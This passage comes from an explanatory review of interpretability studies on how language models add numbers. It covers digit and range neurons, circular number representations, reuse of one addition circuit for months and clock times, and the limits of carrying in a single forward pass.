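Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the same features in the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's output on each sum. They then measured how often the contribution was larger for a random sum with some property, such as ending in 7, than for a random sum without it. A neuron unrelated to the property would score 50%. A score near 100% or 0% means the neuron separates the two groups almost perfectly.

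For each possible last digit of the sum, at least one neuron scored 90% or more, or 10% or less. The best one for sums ending in 1 reached 99.9%. Neurons for the tens digit were also common, but their patterns were noisier. Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may estimate the whole sum rather than compute its tens digit, which would match the approximate route in Claude.

As a check, they searched for neurons that track the remainder when the sum is divided by each number from 2 to 9. They found almost none except for one neuron each for 2 and 5, the prime factors of 10. Nikankin and colleagues list a wider set, including a neuron for answers divisible by 8. The results don't contradict each other, because that neuron is used for subtraction and the list also covers remainders of the numbers in the question.

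For sums, the replication estimates contributions without testing them by ablation or patching. Still, it shows that the exact last digit and the vaguer tens digit also appear in the neurons of another company's model, so they are not products of Anthropic's substitute features.

### How accurate does the estimate have to be?

A range neuron and a last-digit neuron look like two unrelated rules, but together they can form an exact method. Suppose that the model has an estimate $E$ of the sum $S$, and that it knows the last digit of $S$ exactly. It then picks the number nearest to $E$ that ends in that digit. The candidates are ten apart, so the answer is right whenever

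$$|E - S| < 5$$

For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 is three away from 95 and seven away from 85, so the model picks 95. With an estimate of 88, it would pick 85.

Knowing the last digit means the estimate can be much less accurate. To identify a whole number by itself, an estimate has to be within half a unit, but if the last digit is known, it only has to be within five units. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers using only their positions along it. The line fitted very well, with an R² of 0.997, but this method gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

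The estimate can't be too rough, though. Rounding 36 to 40 and 59 to 60 gives 100, which is exactly halfway between 95 and 105, so it doesn't favor either one. If the model represents each number to within 2, the estimate is off by at most 4, which is close enough. The estimate has to include the units at least roughly, and including them accounts for the carry. The tens alone give 30 + 50 = 80, and the units add about 15, which moves the total into the nineties without a separate carry signal.

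Several wide ranges can narrow down the answer to 226 − 68 in the same way. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180, together with a last digit of 8, leaves 158, 168 and 178. A second neuron for answers between, say, 130 and 160 would leave only 158.

### Two circles and no separate carry

The clock leads to the same condition. On a circle of period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. The angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. On a circle of period 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of all numbers that end in 5.

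The angle on the larger circle also gives the tens digit. The nineties occupy the arc from 324° to 360°, which includes 342°. The tens of the two numbers contribute 288° and the units another 54°. Ten units are worth 36°, so the units move the angle from the eighties into the nineties, and adding the angles therefore includes the carry.

Consecutive numbers that end in 5 are 36° apart on the circle of period 100. Once the circle of period 10 has fixed the last digit, the angle on the circle of period 100 needs to be accurate only to within 18°, or five units. So the circle of period 100 can provide the estimate, and the circle of period 10 the last digit.

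We can also work out which mistakes this method should make. As in the modular-addition networks, suppose that the score of each candidate is the sum of the cosines of its distances from the true answer, with all four circles counting equally. For a true answer of 95, the scores are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
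| 94 or 96 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The wrong answers that are hardest to tell from the right one are 10 above or below it, because only the largest circle separates them from it. As we would expect, when GPT-J answered with a wrong number, that number was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time.

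Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors of 10 to the last stage, where the model's scores rise and fall with a period of 10. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high. A missed carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but then the errors should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of that.

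The sums go up to 198, but 34 and 134 fall at the same point on a circle of period 100. The line in the helix could separate the two, since it only has to be accurate to within 50. Many of GPT-J's neurons also affect the answer scores with a period of about 200, which Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest may separate sums below 100 from those above.

Some of these rules of thumb look like parts of a clock. The addition neuron for answers ending in 64 raises the scores of 63, 163, 164, 263, 363, 364 and 464, among others, so its effect repeats every hundred. Another addition neuron fits this pattern poorly, because it raises the scores of 250 to 259 without an equal effect on 150 to 159. Waves also poorly describe Claude's features for numbers that begin with certain digits.

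### What is still in dispute

The three accounts therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. In all three, the model copies both numbers to the end of the question, finds properties of the sum there and combines them into an answer. They differ on how exact these parts are, whether the parts form an organised procedure, and what happens where they fail.

The best argument that models add with a bag of heuristics is that the parts are imprecise and redundant. A neuron can match its rule while responding to only 60% of the questions the rule covers, and the model still answers most questions correctly after losing all the neurons for one rule. In a procedure that computes one defined quantity at each step, losing that quantity should make the answer wrong. An algorithm would also make no mistakes within its range, but GPT-J gets one in five two-digit sums wrong, and Llama 3 8B gets 3%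 of additions wrong in a test with no numbers above 300. The evidence for a clock algorithm is weakest in Llama, even though it adds more accurately than GPT-J.

The best argument that models add by an algorithm is that simple parts can form an organised whole. Each logic gate in a pocket calculator follows a much simpler rule than any of these rules of thumb, yet the calculator adds exactly because of how the gates are connected. In both GPT-J and Claude, the parts work in a definite order, processing information about each number first and properties of the sum later. A last-digit neuron can't promote answers ending in 5 until the model has combined the 6 and the 9. Redundancy is also compatible with an algorithm, since a network can store one quantity in many neurons. Claude's answer changed predictably to 98, as we would expect if the last digit were a defined intermediate step.

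This second argument is stronger on organisation than on exactness. Nikankin and colleagues describe the combination of rules as unordered, but their circuit has stages, and their ablations don't test whether the rules are independent. They have a better case that the method is inexact. The last digit seems to be nearly exact in Llama, while everything that determines the tens digit is approximate. The method would be exact if the estimate always stayed within 5 of the sum, but nothing guarantees this.

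The reason the models fail therefore matters. If GPT-J runs a sound procedure imprecisely, its estimate should be too low by more than 5 on the sums where its answer is too low by 10, and correcting the estimate should correct the answer. If it only has a set of rules with gaps, its failures should depend on which rules are weak for the pair of numbers being added. GPT-J's errors are concentrated at exactly 10, which favours the first explanation. For Llama 3 8B, the slightly weaker support on failed questions fits both explanations.

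Tests on longer numbers would distinguish the possibilities more clearly. Combining a single estimate with a last digit soon becomes impractical, because the estimate's error must stay below 5, which is 5% of a sum near 100 but only 0.0005% of a sum near a million. A model with further circles of period 1,000, 10,000 and so on would avoid this problem, because each circle would have to be accurate only to within 18° once the smaller ones had fixed the lower digits. Its typical errors would be 10, 100 or 1,000. Llama 3 8B tends to miss by a multiple of 10 or 100 when it adds several numbers, which is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove it.

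The models in these studies date from 2021 to 2024, and the studies used only numbers that the models read as single tokens. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly even between 99 and 100, so Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers below 100. Models that read one digit at a time must first combine the digits into a number, so they may add differently. Short sums also leave out the hardest part of column addition, which is carrying across many columns, because a carry can cross at most two or three. In sums this short, a model can use an estimate instead of carrying.

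## Do language models reuse one adding mechanism across different tasks?

To answer "What month is six months after August?", a person can add 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and then convert 14 to February. There are only 144 such questions with offsets of up to a year, so a language model might instead learn from text to associate "August" and "six months" with "February", without adding. It could learn separate associations for weekdays, clock times and sums written in digits.

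If the same part of the model does the addition in all these cases, separate associations can't explain its answers. The model would have something more like an algorithm, which applies the same steps to the numbers however a question presents them. Experiments that use only sums written in digits can't show whether the model reuses one part in this way.

### Months on a circle

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times, along with plain sums of numbers up to 100. Months lie on a circle inside the model, which suggests that it could add angles, as the modular-addition networks do. August is at 240°, so adding six months, or half a turn, would lead to 60°, the position of February, with no extra step for passing December.

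The model's accuracy doesn't fit this method. With offsets of up to 24 months, the model got every question right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when the answer fell in a later year. If the model simply turned the circle, it should be equally accurate on both.

### Finding what to swap

To find out where the model combines the month and the offset, the researchers used a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry one quantity, such as the starting month. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are these directions, then a swap changes the vector $h_o$ of the original question to

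$$h = h_o + R\,(R^T h_c - R^T h_o)$$

where $h_c$ is the vector from another question. Everything outside the chosen directions stays the same. The search adjusts the directions, but not the model, until swaps have the intended effect. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

Swapping the starting month at the last token of the question, just before the MLP in layer 18, worked 93% of the time, and swapping the offset there worked 98% of the time. Eight of the 4,096 directions were enough for each swap. After that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could swap the result instead. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The same layer stood out for weekdays, hours and plain sums, although the researchers searched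 for the directions separately in each task. In plain sums, the two inputs were harder to separate, and swapping one worked only 62% to 64% of the time.

### Moving a sum into a question about months

The search chooses directions that make swaps succeed within one task, so swaps between tasks are a stricter test. Feucht and colleagues took the result of a plain sum, such as 6 + 8 = 14, and put it into a question about months. If the model represents both results as ordinary numbers, it should answer February, whatever the original question was. The swap worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of calendar and clock question.

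They also moved results the other way, from month questions into plain sums. When they inserted the result of "six months after August", the model tended to output 14, and it never became more likely to output the name of a month. Results of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers in the plain sum. On a twelve-month circle, 3 and 15 would share the same position, so this is the best evidence that the model adds first and converts to a month afterwards.

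The swaps also showed that the model sometimes added correctly but gave the wrong month. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the right answer is June. Among month questions that the model got wrong, 63% of the swaps into plain sums produced the correct total, so the error in those cases came from turning the total into a month.

Swapping in a result of 14 also made 114 more likely, and sometimes made it the most likely answer. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in these questions because the totals are always small. Circles with periods of up to 100 would have the same effect, since 14 and 114 are at the same point on each.

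### Steering by angle

The next experiment tested whether the sum is stored as angles, as in the helix account of addition. The researchers used only plain sums to fit linear probes for the cosine and sine of the total's angle at each period from 1 to 150. They found the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which are consistent with the decimal structure seen in other models.

They then used these probes to change the angles in questions about months. "What is four months after March?" has a total of 7 (3 + 4). To change it to 6, they moved the angle from 252° to 216° on the circle of period 10, from 144° to 72° on the circle of period 5, and likewise on the other circles. The answer should then change from July to June. Averaged over all the questions, the probability shifted to the intended month. The probes had never been fitted to month questions, so this supports the view that both tasks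 use the same circles.

However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal radius. Even then, the method mostly failed on "three months after January", though it worked for most targets on "seven months after January". The researchers' summary, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Such a large change shows that later layers can respond to the circles, but not that the circles alone normally determine the answer. The swaps are better evidence for a shared sum because they used vectors at their natural strength, but they give less evidence about its form.

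### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 whose output lies mostly along the directions that carry the sum. They found 28 for plain addition, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. All the neurons they found for months and weekdays were among these 28, as were all but one of those for hours. They then zeroed either these neurons or all the others in the layer.

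| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, offsets up to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, offsets up to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, offsets up to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |

In the last column, the 28 neurons still depended on the rest of the network, which was intact. Attention had to bring the numbers together, and later layers had to produce the answer. The result also depends on the wording. When the question about hours concerned the time of a flight, accuracy was 39% in the intact model, 23% without the 28 neurons and 20% with only those neurons kept. The rest of the layer therefore mattered at least as much for that question as the 28 neurons did.

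The 28 neurons form groups by period. A neuron with period 5 has a similar level of activity for totals of 2, 7, 12 and so on, and its output points along the circle of the same period. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two weighted sums, and in the calendar and clock questions about 17 of the 28 use one sum for the starting point and the other for the offset. In one neuron, the first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. The clock method needs products like this, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J.

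### 18 + 4 on the circles

To answer "It is now 18:00. What time will it be in four hours?", the model has to add 18 and 4. The totals in these questions go up to 71. On each circle, every neuron in the matching group contributes a small arrow along a fixed line. The neuron's activity sets the arrow's length and whether it points forwards or backwards along that line. The arrows add up to one that points roughly to the angle of the sum. The table shows the exact angles.

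| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Totals that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 22 |

As with the circles of periods 10 and 100, the longest period can be imprecise because the shorter ones narrow the choice. The circle of period 20 leaves four possible totals. On the circle of period 50, the closest of these to 22 is 62, which is 72° away, so an error of less than 36° doesn't change the answer.

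Two of the 28 neurons have the shortest period and track only whether the total is even or odd. Removing just those two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

### What remains unexplained

The set of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. When the researchers kept only these neurons in layer 18, most of the extra mistakes in plain addition came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests some neurons with long periods are missing. The plain sums in the tests went no higher than 100 + 100, and none of the questions required subtraction, such as finding the month "four months before July".

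The evidence for weekdays is also less consistent. Swaps worked best with Monday numbered 5, while steering worked best with Saturday numbered 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results makes a match easier to find, so for weekdays the ablations are better evidence than the swaps.

How the model turns 14 into February is still unknown. Its accuracy on month questions was 100% for totals up to 12, 68% for totals from 13 to 24, and 31% for totals from 25 to 36. An exact procedure for subtracting twelves should not get worse so quickly. The model may instead have learned which month goes with each total, but less well for larger totals. It also did poorly when asked directly for the remainder of a sum after division by 12.

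These results all come from one model, and another seems to differ. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) searched Gemma 4 12B, a newer model that also reads images, for directions that carry the answer. The directions that best matched waves accounted for only 23% of the full set's effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Gemma also reuses its directions only in part. Within a single format, text or images, the directions found for addition or subtraction had, on average, 77% of the normal effect on the other operation. Between written sums and pictures of the same sums, they had 53% of the normal effect, which rose to 91% after the researchers rotated and rescaled the changes. The model thus arranges numbers in much the same way for text and images but places them along different directions. These measurements come from shortly before the answer, so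 they don't show whether the same neurons do the adding.

### Symbols, word problems and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether the neurons in the bag-of-heuristics account depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by how much patching them changed the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest when they took the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer.

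To test whether these shared neurons were sufficient in Llama 3 8B, researchers replaced the activity of all other neurons in the later layers with averages. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer restored nearly all of the right answer's score. To test whether the shared neurons were necessary, the researchers replaced only those neurons' activity with averages, and the score fell quickly. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. As in the study of months, the tests left attention and the earlier layers intact.

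Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

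The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. By this point in the network, the neurons in the successful run already hold information about the answer, so copying their values into the failed run may simply supply that information. The result shows that the model can use the same neurons' output in either format, but not why the failed run went wrong. Different attention heads might have brought in the wrong numbers in that run.

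Numbers written as words are a harder test of reuse. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models on addition and subtraction. Median accuracy was 87% with digits, as in "44 + 22 =", but 36% with English words and 7% with Italian ones. For each format, they identified the 1% of neurons with the most influence on the answer. On average, the sets for digits and English words had about a quarter of their neurons in common, compared with about 1% expected for two random sets of that size.

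The sharing also mattered for accuracy. In 12 of the 13 models, the neurons used for digits contributed more on English questions the model got right than on those it got wrong. When these neurons contributed little, the answer was almost always wrong. So these models have a partly shared mechanism for addition, but they don't use it reliably.

### How reuse can arise in training

Goodfire's explanation for reuse is economy. A network has a limited number of parameters, so training favours using the same ones for related tasks. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, watched this happen in a two-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59. Some of its questions contained variables, as in

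$$c = 1,\quad b = 17,\quad a = 42,\quad b + 19 = \,?$$

where the answer is 36. The researchers left about 30% of the number pairs out of training in every form. If the network never saw 1 + 3, it never saw $c = 1$ followed by $c + 3$ either. They also kept some variables out of certain positions, so the network might see $14 + b$ but never $b + 14$. After training, it got 99.4% of questions with new number pairs right and 99.6% of those with variables in new positions.

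The network first finds the number assigned to each variable and then adds. In the first layer, attention adds each variable's name to the vector of its number and copies the names in the question to the final position. In the second layer, attention matches the names and copies the corresponding numbers. The MLP then receives almost the same vector for $b + 19$ with $b = 17$ as for 17 + 19. Given the two copied numbers without any variables or surrounding text, the MLP produced the right answer for all but two of the 3,481 possible pairs (99.94%).

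The network learned plain addition first. Accuracy on questions with variables rose sharply later, at about step 5,300 of training, as attention began to find the right numbers. The researchers' analysis of a simplified network explains this order. Once the MLP can add, sending it the number assigned to a variable immediately improves the answer, so training strengthens that connection. This happened only when questions with two variables were at least about a fifth as common as plain sums.

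The design made reuse likely because the researchers had removed the MLP from the first layer, leaving only one MLP to do any adding. That MLP could still have used different neurons for variables, but the nearly identical inputs are good evidence that it didn't. A model with 32 layers could learn several adding mechanisms in different places, so the evidence from Llama is more informative about language models.

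### Does a shared set of heuristics count as an algorithm?

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe Llama's shared circuit as "a truly general and reliable algorithm" and note that it consists of parallel computations that are each ambiguous alone. Naganna and colleagues sort shared neurons of a similar kind into families of heuristics, such as those that respond to a range or a remainder. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons fell into exactly the same families in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%. Neurons shared across formats may therefore play somewhat different roles in each.

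Parts that are each ambiguous can together make up an exact method, as the frequencies do in modular addition. A group of neurons with period 5 carries out one step of such a method if it gives the right remainder after division by 5 for every pair of numbers.

The results on months are strong evidence for a defined intermediate step. Llama forms a total that later layers can turn into either "14" or "February", depending on the question, and researchers can move that total from one task to another. This is hard to explain with separate rules that each promote particular answers, because a neuron that only raises the score of the token "14" would not help the model answer "February".

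Reuse is weaker evidence that the mechanism is exact, because a model could also use one memorised table of sums, or the same incomplete set of heuristics, for many kinds of question. Llama 3.1 8B gets about 3% of plain sums of numbers up to 100 wrong, so its shared component isn't known to be exact over that range. The whole process of answering a question about months isn't reliable, since the model fails on nearly half the questions that go past December. The shared component looks like an imprecise version of an exact method for adding small numbers, and the steps that supply its inputs and interpret its results are less reliable than the addition.

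## How far can language models carry in one pass, and what changes when they write out the steps?

When a language model answers a long sum directly, it writes the leading digit first, and it has one pass through its layers to work out whether a carry reaches that digit. Small transformers can resolve a whole carry chain in one pass if their training included enough long chains. Language models trained on ordinary text mostly seem to predict the carry from the next column alone.

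### One column ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied open models from 2023 and 2024, including Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all of which write one digit per token. They fitted linear probes to the models' activity just before the models wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer. The probes could read that digit well and the tens digit less well. They got the units digit right less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

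From this they proposed a simple rule. To write a digit, the model adds the digits in that column and checks the sum of the next column to the right. That sum settles the carry unless it is 9, in which case the model guesses. In 147 + 293, the tens sum to 13, so the first digit must be 4. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens sum to 9, and without checking the units the model can't tell whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

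With random digits, a column sums to 9 one time in ten. A fair guess is then wrong half the time, so the rule gets about 5% of digits wrong. At that rate, it would get about 60% of ten-digit sums entirely right, and a little over a third of twenty-digit sums. Baeumel and colleagues put the accuracy for one digit at 97.4% rather than 95% because they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, even though 9 is the most common.

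When the prompt contained no worked example, Gemma 2 2B got 92.2% of first digits right, Mistral 94.0% and Gemma 2 9B 98.8%. A model that looks only one column ahead can get at most about 96% right, because when that column sums to 9, its best guess is no carry, which is correct about 55% of the time. Gemma 2 9B must therefore be using some information from further right.

Accuracy on selected sums also suggests this. The table shows how often the first digit was right, with 100 sums of each kind.

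| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't sum to 9 | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Tens start a carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, units start a carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

Nearly all the mistakes are on the sums the rule predicts will be hard, but the models do better on those sums than the rule predicts. A model that ignored the units digits would treat the last two kinds of sum alike, so its scores on them would add up to about 100%. These models' scores add up to between 143% and 174%.

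### Adding more than two numbers

When more numbers are added, the carry can be larger, and more column sums don't determine the carry on their own. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits sum to 28. The units column of four numbers can carry anything from 0 to 3, so the tens column carries 2 if its total stays below 30 and 3 if it reaches 30.

For $k$ numbers, up to ten, the carry is at most $k - 1$. A column sum is therefore uncertain if its last digit is one of the $k - 1$ highest, such as 7, 8 or 9 when $k = 4$. With random digits, every last digit is equally likely, so a fair guess between two possible carries gives an error rate of

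$$\frac{k-1}{10} \times \frac{1}{2}$$

| Numbers added | Uncertain last digits | Predicted accuracy, random digits | Prediction of Baeumel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 95% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 7 to 9 | 85% | 87.8% |
| 6 | 5 to 9 | 75% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 3 to 9 | 65% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 1 to 9 | 55% | 55.5% |

The accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma models on the first digit closely followed their predicted curve, then fell below it at around eight numbers. Baeumel and colleagues take this as further evidence for the rule and describe the curve as an upper bound.

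However, the bound assumes fair guesses, and a model adding several numbers could guess much better than that. If the tens digits of four numbers sum to 29, any carry from the units will bring the total to at least 30, and the units produce a carry 93% of the time. If the tens digits sum to 27, reaching 30 requires a carry of 3, which happens about 2% of the time. A model that looked one column ahead and always chose the likelier carry would get about 95% of first digits right with four numbers. The lower measured accuracy therefore suggests poor guessing, or some other difficulty with longer questions, in addition to a short lookahead.

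### Models that write three digits at once

Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer as one token, and it got every first digit right in both of the hard groups above. To make it carry between tokens, the researchers gave it six-digit sums. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when the carry started in the tens and passed through a hundreds column that summed to 9, as in 111,382 + 111,634.

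The larger Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern. It got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of those where the carry started in the hundreds, and 48% where it started in the tens. About a fifth of the answers were wrong at this digit even without carries, so a short lookahead can't be the only problem.

The result is odd if three-digit tokens act as digits in base 1000. The last tokens of the example sum to 382 + 634 = 1016, which exceeds 999 and so produces a carry on its own. A model that added whole tokens would do no worse on this sum than on 721 + 435 = 1156. The models may be using the separate digits within each token. They may also be estimating the total, in which case 1016 is harder because it is closer to 1000.

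### Separate neurons for separate digits

In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for neurons that each handle one digit position. They ranked the MLP neurons of several models by how well each neuron's activity distinguished the digit pairs in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units.

They then swapped these neurons' activity between questions without carries. Llama 3 8B normally answers 347 + 231 with 578. Replacing the activity of its units neurons with their activity on 261 + 512 = 773 should change the answer to 573. Across 200 pairs of questions, the swap produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were only 15% to 34%.

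Together, the groups also covered an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in each relevant Llama 3 8B layer. The swaps show that the model can change one digit of its answer separately from the others, but they don't narrow the calculation down to a few neurons.

In Llama 3 8B, the neurons for the units digit don't seem to send the carry. When their activity was replaced with activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry, an answer of 578 mostly moved towards 572. Had they also sent the carry, it would have moved towards 582. This fits the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model computes the last digit and the rough size of the sum through separate routes.

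Gemma 2 9B works differently, because it writes one digit at a time. While it prepares the hundreds digit, it has a large group of neurons for the hundreds and a smaller one for the tens, but the method found none for the units. *The Lookahead Limitation* tested whether the tens group supplies the carry. If it does, replacing the group's activity during 347 + 231 = 578 with its activity from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry, should change the first digit from 5 to 6. The probability of 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of 6 rose by 48.8. This shows that the tens neurons provide information about the tens column when the model writes the hundreds digit. The test doesn't show whether other parts of the model use the units.

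### Attention heads for longer carries

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, varied the distance from the leading digit to the column that decides its carry. In 35556 + 24447, the three middle columns each sum to 9, so a carry from the units, four columns away, reaches the leading digit. In 35556 + 24442, the units don't produce a carry. The table shows accuracy on both kinds of sum for two older models that read numbers one digit at a time.

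| Distance to the deciding column | Mistral 7B: carry, no carry | Gemma 7B: carry, no carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99%, 98% | 99%, 99% |
| 4 | 30%, 80% | 81%, 37% |
| 6 | 20%, 67% | 50%, 32% |
| 10 | 18%, 23% | 25%, 27% |

At a distance of four, each pair of scores adds up to only a little over 100%, so the models barely distinguish sums that need a carry from sums that don't. Mistral mostly leaves the carry out, and Gemma mostly adds one.

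To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran the model on a sum with a carry, recorded what a head copied from the deciding digit, and inserted it into a run on a sum without a carry. When the deciding digit was one column away, a few heads raised the probability of the digit with the carry by up to about 50 percentage points. These heads attend to the two digits of the next column and shift by one column with each digit the model writes. When the researchers ablated the top two in Gemma, accuracy on these sums fell from 99% to 1.5%, mostly because the model left out the carry.

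Different heads had the most influence at other distances, so the paper describes separate heads for carries of different lengths. The evidence for a head that handles direct carries is good, but the heads for longer carries contribute very little. The largest effect at a distance of two was only about 2 percentage points.

The researchers also tried to repair Mistral without retraining it. For each digit, a program worked out the correct carry and used it to adjust a few attention weights. Accuracy on random 20-digit sums rose from 2% to 38%. This shows that some of the failures came from attending to the wrong column, but not that Mistral could have found the carries itself, since the program supplied them. Accuracy was still close to zero at 60 digits, partly because the model often added digits from different columns.

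When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B further on sums with many long carry chains, the model kept its attention heads for the next column and developed two others. One becomes active while the model reads the question and seems to detect which columns pass on a carry. The other then attends to the column where the carry starts. A model trained on chains of up to ten columns was 99.7% accurate at a distance of four. Ablating either new head reduced this to between 52% and 55% but had no effect at distances of one and two. The short lookahead is therefore not a fixed limit of the architecture, although accuracy dropped sharply on chains longer than those in training.

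### Carrying as a noisy threshold

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They define this quantity, the carry potential, as

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The ten-digit adder with 36 hand-set parameters relies on a similar weighted sum, but with very precise arithmetic.

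If the model's estimate contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it will sometimes fall on the wrong side of a whole number. The chance of this is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point and $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. Errors should be common when the potential is close to a whole number and very rare when it is halfway between two.

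Wen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025. As expected, errors peaked where the potential was close to a whole number. A noise level of about 0.05 fitted best and explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. At that level, a potential of 1.5 is safe, while one of 1.05 leads to an error about 16% of the time. The potential for the leading digit is 1.003 in 555 + 448 and 0.999 in 555 + 444, so the model would get that digit wrong nearly half the time in both sums.

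This also explains why models do better than the one-column rule. When the next column sums to 9, the potential can be anywhere from 0.9 to almost 1.1, and noise rarely matters at the ends of that range. If we apply the same noise level to the two hard groups of three-digit sums, assuming random digits, we expect about 68% of first digits to be right when a carry arrives and 76% when none does. Gemma 2 2B scored 68% and 75%. The close match is partly luck, since the noise level came from another model and a different task, and Gemma 2 9B would need less noise.

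The evidence from inside Qwen is less decisive. The researchers pushed its final-layer activity from the average for "4 with a carry of 1" towards the average for "5 with a carry of 2". Answers near the boundary switched after a smaller push than answers far from it. But this close to the output, the difference between the two averages may simply be the difference between answering 4 and answering 5, so the experiment doesn't show that earlier layers compute a potential.

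One probe estimated the column's own sum, another estimated the incoming carry, and a program combined the two into a digit. This got 86.7% of digits right. Replacing the estimated column sum with the true one raised accuracy to 90.5%, while replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised it to 96.0%, so most of the error came from estimating the carry.

### What tests of many models found

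Estimates of how well language models add vary widely. In an October 2025 version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues surveyed 180 public language models and found that only 7% could add reliably. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that most of the open models it tested were almost perfect at addition without any worked examples. Qwen3-8B got nearly all its additions right but only about 57% of its subtractions. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025), twelve leading models scored between 73.8% and 99.8% on sums of two numbers. These figures depend on which models are tested, how long the numbers are and what accuracy counts as reliable, so the 7% figure doesn't describe language models in general.

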